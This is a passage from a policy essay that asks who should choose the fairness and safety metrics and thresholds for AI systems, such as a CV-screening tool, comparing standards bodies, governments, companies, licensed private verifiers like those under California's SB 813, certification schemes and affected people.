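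This could also be unlawful. Under the Meroni doctrine, named after judgments from 1958, EU institutions may not give private bodies broad discretionary power. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that if a court decided CEN and CENELEC were using such power to make rules, it could treat the system of harmonised standards as an unlawful delegation. Their article is about the 2021 draft, but the concern remains under the final Act. In a position paper on the 2024 law, the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute, argues that the Act's standards and conformity assessments risk relying too heavily on private governance. The two court rulings described earlier made harmonised standards easier to challenge and to read, but didn't decide whether a private committee may set a threshold for discrimination.

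One response is to let more people into the standards committees. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the direct involvement of all stakeholders highly desirable for both the legitimacy and the quality of the standards. But most of the experts consulted for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) considered the barriers to civil society participation prohibitive, and later disputes over who sits on JTC 21 suggest that these barriers remain.

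Hadfield and Clark don't think openness would be enough, because they object to private bodies making these decisions at all. Their objection seems too strong for decisions like how to handle missing data on applicants' sex, which standards committees are good at making. It is much more convincing against a committee that decides how large a gap between men and women is acceptable.

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) describe what a standards body can do when a law uses a word like "fairness". It can answer the ethical question itself, which raises the problem of whether it has the legitimacy to do so. It can also look for an existing consensus and record it, as one major standards body has historically done. But if no real consensus exists, the standard gives a false sense of safety and leaves developers or users to answer the ethical question.

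They recommend a third option, "ethical disclosure by default". The standard would specify minimum tests, documentation and public reporting, and people closer to the system's use would decide whether the results are acceptable. The CV vendor might have to use prescribed methods to calculate and publish women's impact ratio, error rates for each sex and the effect of a career gap. An employer and its works council could then decide whether to use the tool.

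This keeps engineers out of the first and third decisions, but its success depends on who makes the local decisions. Job applicants have no seat on an employer's works council. New York's hiring law also relies on disclosure, and very few employers disclosed anything. Under a mandatory standard for vendors, employers would at least not decide for themselves whether they were covered.

### Public authorities and measurement institutes

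A legislature or regulator has authority that a standards committee lacks, because voters can remove the people responsible. A public measurement institute such as NIST doesn't sell the products it tests, so it can run the same test on competing tools with no product of its own to favour. The British government said it set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 because it believed governments should provide "publicly accountable evaluations".

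China has gone furthest in setting numerical thresholds. Its 2023 rules for generative AI were as general as most Western principles, but by 2024 a national standards committee had turned them into specific tests. A developer needs a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first kind and no more than 5% of the second. The second limit prevents a model from passing by refusing everything.

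These tests show that a state can produce precise AI metrics quickly. But precision isn't enough, because the rules behind the tests require services to uphold "core socialist values". A government that can set a refusal rate can also decide which political questions a model must refuse. A government's authority makes a threshold legitimate only if the public can contest that threshold.

In democracies, the usual objections to governments setting the metrics are that they are slow, lack technical staff and change their minds after elections. An American executive order of October 2023 directed NIST to develop benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI. A new administration rescinded the order in January 2025, although its own plan later that year again gave NIST work on standards and evaluation. Policy on the four-fifths rule has also shifted, and the Justice Department now calls the guidelines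 behind it unconstitutional. A private standard would probably not have changed so abruptly.

Hadfield and Clark also doubt that public employees would invent the tools needed to supervise AI, even if governments could hire enough engineers. "This is just not what the public sector is good at," they write. This objection applies less to a ministry choosing a pass mark than to one building the tests. To choose a pass mark, a ministry needs advice from experts but doesn't need to employ the people who write the software.

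Some of the companies that would have to pass the tests now want governments to set them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) describes how Anthropic's position changed. In 2024 the company expected outside testing to eventually become a legal requirement but thought nobody yet knew the right standards. By June 2026 Dario Amodei wanted mandatory tests of the most powerful models for risks in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Under his proposal, a government body could block or reverse a release.

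Amodei uses the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aircraft, as a model. For aircraft software, the FAA accepts an industry standard as one way to show compliance, so it keeps the authority without writing every test. But a public threshold does little good without the money to check it, and Hadfield and Clark cite the same agency as a warning. Its supervision of Boeing was badly underfunded before two crashes of the 737 MAX, and its inspectors had reported this repeatedly.

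### Companies and industry consortia

The people who built a system know best how it works and can test it before anyone else has access. They can also change a test within days of finding a new fault. For instance, a vendor's engineers would be the first to know that a new version of the CV tool misreads two-column layouts. Companies also have to work with the results, so they are less likely to specify a test that nobody can run.

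Consortia try to turn this knowledge into tests that let buyers compare products. MLCommons, a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations, released the first version of its AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. The benchmark sends a chatbot prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime and self-harm, and grades its responses from "Poor" to "Excellent". MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret so that developers can't train their models on them. If vendors of hiring tools pooled matched CVs into a similar benchmark, employers could compare the tools on one test instead of relying on each vendor's own figures.

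A shared benchmark still involves all three decisions. MLCommons members chose the 12 hazards and how to count bad answers. Most of their benchmark's grades depend on how a chatbot compares with reference models, so a good grade means that the chatbot does well by the industry's present standards. It doesn't show that the public would accept the remaining failures. A hiring benchmark graded this way could give a high mark to the least biased of several biased tools.

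In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's own standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Because OpenAI had a commercial reason to release the model, its decision is good evidence against the view that internal tests are always for show.

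The other event was Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause whether or not its competitors did. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) covers a November statement whose organisers cite this decision. A company that pauses alone may only let less careful competitors get ahead. That is a possible defence of the change, but it is also a reason for a threshold that binds all of them, which no single company can set.

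OpenAI could have lowered its standard instead of shelving the model, and Anthropic did withdraw a commitment that had become inconvenient. Companies therefore have a good claim to help with measurement, but only a weak claim to decide what result is good enough. An internal limit stricter than the public one does no harm, and publishing it lets outsiders hold the company to it.

### Licensed private verifiers

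Hadfield and Clark want to combine a government's authority with private firms' technical skill. They first published the idea in 2019 and call it a regulatory market. It would work in four steps:

1. The government sets an outcome, either as a number, such as an accident rate, or as a principle, such as a ban on hiring practices with an unjustifiable disparate impact.
2. It licenses several private regulators, each of which has to show that its methods achieve the outcome.
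3. Every company covered by the law has to buy the services of one of them, but it can choose and later switch.
4. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that misses the outcome.

The private regulators could write rules and collect fines, but the main aim is for them to invent better tests. One might sample every ranking that the CV tool produces, while another might send it matched applications. They would compete on cost and efficiency but, in theory, not on strictness, because each has to achieve the same outcome to keep its licence.

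The model could also reduce duplication between countries. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven regulators of facial recognition. Three check whether the training data are representative, three run statistical tests on the results, and one asks jury-like panels of ordinary people whether the system treats people fairly. Canada licenses all seven, Japan excludes the one that uses panels because it doesn't trust them, and the United Arab Emirates excludes the three that check only training data. A company that hires one of the statistical testers can sell in all three countries, although each country keeps its own target.

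*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies much the same idea to the most advanced models. It predicts that AI agents will let small teams do far more of the oversight, and proposes that competing private bodies work out how. Neither proposal is entirely disinterested. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market, although the proposal would also give a government power over the company.

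The obvious danger is that vendors will choose the most lenient verifier. Suppose a verifier of hiring tools has 40 clients that each pay $50,000 a year, and an easier test would attract ten more. Leniency would raise its income from $2 million to $2.5 million. If the government revokes its licence on finding out and the verifier loses the year's income, its expected income from leniency is

(1 − q) × $2.5 million

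where q is the chance that the government finds out. This is more than the honest $2 million whenever q is below 20%. A verifier that also cared about its income in later years would need less of a deterrent, but the chance of discovery can't be negligible. New York's enforcement department found only about 6% of the violations that state auditors found.

Hadfield and Clark accept that verifiers may help their clients cheat, but argue that supervising five or ten verifiers is easier than supervising a thousand AI companies, and that each verifier has a reason to expose a competitor whose checks are lax. Their example of failure is the credit rating agencies, which gave unreliable ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the law shielded them from liability and no public body formally supervised them. Competition among verifiers also requires enough customers. Thousands of employers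 could support several verifiers of hiring tools, but a handful of leading AI developers might not.

Even if government sets the outcome, as claimed, the elected legislature may decide little of it. In the proposal's most detailed example, a private tester must give "high confidence" that a model won't help terrorists make biological weapons. A group of experts in the licensing agency would decide what counts as high confidence. The decision would stay inside a public body, but the legislature would have settled only the undisputed point that such weapons are bad.

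### What became of California's bill

In 2025, California State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, a bill that would have written a version of this model into law. It would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. As an incentive, developers would have gained a defence against lawsuits. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the victim could have won only by proving intentional misconduct.

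The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) severely criticized this. It gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified software for self-driving cars, puts the cars on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have held either the company or the software's developer liable for negligence. The committee also expected certifiers to lower their standards to compete for business.

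The bill had few safeguards against that. Each certifier would have proposed its own way of measuring risk, the Attorney General could not have modified the plan, and the certifier would have audited its own independence. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, estimated that only a handful of bodies had the expertise to qualify and counted itself among them. Supporters, including several AI academics, replied that ordinary agencies couldn't keep up with the technology and that independent experts could set strong standards while remaining accountable to government. The bill changed a great deal over the next year and a half.

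| Version of SB 813 | Who would choose the metrics | What a developer would gain in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private certifiers, in plans the Attorney General could not modify | A defence against all claims for injury or damage except those for intentional misconduct |
| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | Private certifiers, within baseline requirements from the Attorney General | A presumption that it took due care, which a victim could rebut |
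| Mid-2026 | A state commission, with a minimum standard and an advanced one | An audit that a court may consider but that doesn't decide the case |
| Law of September 2026 | Private verifiers, which propose metrics when they apply to a state agency | The same as in mid-2026 |

The commission would have come closest to letting the public decide. Its seven members were to include people from large and small AI businesses, an academic, representatives of civil society and of workers, and the Attorney General. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and everything else that uses AI. To address this, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested working groups for particular subjects. This seems right, because a commission can choose a threshold for hiring after specialists have explained the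 drawbacks of each option.

The final law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, has working groups but no commission. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text. By January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". An applicant submits the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use, and the agency judges whether the applicant is competent and independent. The agency's working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency consults consumer and labour groups "as appropriate".

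Developers don't have to hire a verifier. A verifier may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The trial in Gujarat suggests this restriction may not be enough, because auditors there became much more truthful only after the researchers also stopped factories from choosing and paying them.

*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the law the first of its kind in the nation, although Connecticut had enacted a pilot programme for such verifiers in June. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

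SB 813 kept the private verifiers from Hadfield and Clark's model but not the features meant to control them. The state sets no outcome that every verifier must achieve, and companies don't have to buy the service. Two designated verifiers could test the CV tool with different fairness metrics and reach opposite conclusions, and the vendor could advertise the better one. Verifiers must send the agency and the legislature yearly reports that summarise their methods, which could make these differences visible. Removing the liability shield is an improvement, since a certificate from a lenient verifier no longer prevents an injured person from suing.

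Other American proposals put more pressure on developers. A bill that the Illinois legislature passed in 2026 would require the largest developers to pay for an independent audit every year, and a federal discussion draft would require one every six months from a licensed verifier. Under the Illinois bill, auditors would check whether a developer complies with the law, including its duty to follow the safety framework it wrote itself, so the developer would still control much of the third decision.

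### A market for certificates

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argued for independent certification in July 2026. They start from the buyer's problem, using the economist George Akerlof's idea of a "market for lemons". Suppose half of the CV tools on the market are careful products worth $100,000 to an employer and half are careless ones worth $40,000, but employers can't tell them apart. An employer would then pay about $70,000 for any of them. If a careful tool costs $80,000 to build, its vendor loses money and leaves the market, leaving only the careless ones.

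Voluntary disclosure doesn't solve this, because a vendor that publishes its tool's weaknesses reveals them to competitors and plaintiffs, which puts it at a disadvantage to vendors that stay silent. A certificate could solve it if buyers trusted the certifier. The paper cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% thought that companies with better responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 27% thought their own firm had the expertise to judge this.

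The team compared ten existing instruments, from the EU's AI Act to corporate toolkits. It rated six as giving buyers no usable signal and only one, a Swiss scheme called the Digital Trust Label, as giving a strong signal. None of the ten required evidence that an AI system benefits the people it serves. The team based its ratings on documents, so they describe what the instruments require, not how well they work.

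The proposed certificate would have several levels, like the LEED scheme for green buildings, which lets a building qualify without a perfect score on every criterion. The lowest level would rely on evidence that many careful companies already collect, and higher ones would require proof of benefit. For the CV tool, that proof might be that the number of capable people with foreign degrees who reach interviews has risen since the employer began using it.

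Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that law and certification do different jobs, in reply to the objection that law is the more legitimate instrument. In their view, law sets a minimum, standards turn it into technical specifications, and certifiers check the result. Certification could also inform buyers while a law is still going through the legislature. Papakonstantinou and colleagues are more concerned that buyers won't care about certification, and want purchasing rules to require it and insurers and investors to ask for it. SOC 2, an American standard for auditing how companies protect customer data, spread this way after large customers began to require it.

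The proposal only partly specifies who should set the metrics. Under the proposal, affected communities should help define benefit, and an institution without ties to the AI industry should do the evaluation. The thresholds for each level would change as measurement improves, but the paper doesn't specify who would change them, so whoever runs the scheme would set all but the legal minimum. That is acceptable for a badge that signals unusual quality, since a vendor can do without it. It would be harder to accept if purchasing rules made the badge compulsory in practice, which is the outcome hoped for in the paper.

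### Affected people and professions

TechEquity, a Californian campaign group, says that people affected by AI "must have agency to shape the technology" that controls their access to jobs, housing and health care. The argument is partly moral, since these people bear the consequences of a bad threshold. They also notice things experts miss. In 2020 Twitter used AI to crop photographs around their most interesting part. Users without access to the code soon saw that it favoured white faces over black ones and women over men, and Twitter later confirmed this.

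Professions have a different kind of knowledge. Hadfield and Clark point out that the scientists, lawyers and compliance staff who work on medical devices see early where AI does not fit the existing rules, for example when a device keeps learning after approval. For the CV tool, experienced recruiters would know that their colleagues rarely read past the thirtieth name, which should determine where in the list the impact ratio is measured.

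The evidence on participation is mixed. The people who chose fairness metrics in the study of credit decisions didn't agree on a single standard, and civil society groups have improved European drafts only by keeping experts in meetings for years. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected this difficulty in 2021, because most affected communities had no experience of standardisation and some had no organisation to represent them at EU level.

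People have had more influence where they could object to a proposal in plain language. A coalition that included TechEquity and a children's rights group told California's senators that SB 813's liability shield would harm innocent victims, and asked them to remove it. Lawyers for consumers made the same request. The senator who introduced the bill weakened the shield after the first hearing, and the final law doesn't contain it. The coalition didn't have to design an alternative metric to get this change, but it did have staff who could read a bill. Business groups also opposed that version of the bill.

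A panel of applicants and recruiters could set a metric if someone showed them the effects of each realistic option, such as how many more capable women would reach the shortlist at a ratio of 0.90 than at 0.80, and how many extra interviews the employer would have to hold. A common objection is that applicants don't know enough statistics, but juries without statistical training already decide discrimination cases after hearing from experts on both sides.

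Representation is the harder problem. Workers have unions, but job applicants have little in common except that they are applying, and those the tool rejects usually never learn why. A union might also care more about its members than about outsiders who want their jobs. Choosing panel members by lot would avoid depending on whichever group is best organised, but twelve people chosen at random might include nobody with a foreign degree, so organisers would have to make sure the groups most at risk were present.

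### The three decisions for the CV tool

The table shows who would make each decision about the hiring tool if one view prevailed completely. Few people hold any of these views in such a pure form.

| View | Which qualities matter? | How to measure them? | How much is enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards bodies | The committee, within the terms of the law | The committee | The committee, or the vendor if the standard gives no number |
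| Public authorities | The legislature | A measurement institute | The regulator |
| Companies | The vendor, under pressure from customers | The vendor or an industry consortium | The vendor |
| Licensed verifiers | The government | Competing verifiers | The government, through its licences |
| Independent certification | The law for the minimum, affected communities for benefits | Standards bodies and certifiers | The law for the minimum, the scheme for higher levels |
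| Affected people and professions | Applicants, recruiters and unions | Experts who answer to them | A representative panel |

Every view gives the second decision largely to people with technical knowledge, so most of the disagreement is about the other two. The views could therefore be combined. For example, after hearing from applicants and recruiters, a legislature could decide that a hiring tool must not disadvantage women, or parents with career gaps. A standards committee could then specify the calculation with help from a public measurement institute, avoiding New York's reliance on the median.

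The regulator would set the threshold and the rule for handling uncertainty before anyone saw the vendor's results, and would publish its reasons. A panel of applicants and recruiters could advise the regulator on the trade-off. Private verifiers could compete to collect the evidence more cheaply or to find faults that the standard test misses. The vendor could adopt a stricter limit, and a certification scheme could reward it for doing so.

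These views can't be fully combined. If each verifier may choose its own definition of fairness, as SB 813 seems to allow, a vendor can pick the verifier whose definition suits its tool. In the earlier example of groups A and B, one verifier could have passed the tool on its positive predictive value and another failed it on its impact ratio, and both would have calculated correctly. A public body has to choose one definition for all verifiers before they can safely compete on how to test.

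A single national threshold also conflicts with the local judgement that Laux and colleagues want. A hospital that hires five nurses a year can't produce enough data for a meaningful ratio, and its staff may have good reasons to care more about whether the tool recognises foreign qualifications. The regulator could set a minimum standard for the vendor, based on applicants pooled from many employers, and let each employer and its staff add requirements for their own vacancies. The hospital could then insist on a test of how the tool handles foreign nursing degrees, but it couldn't waive the regulator's limit on the gap between men and women.
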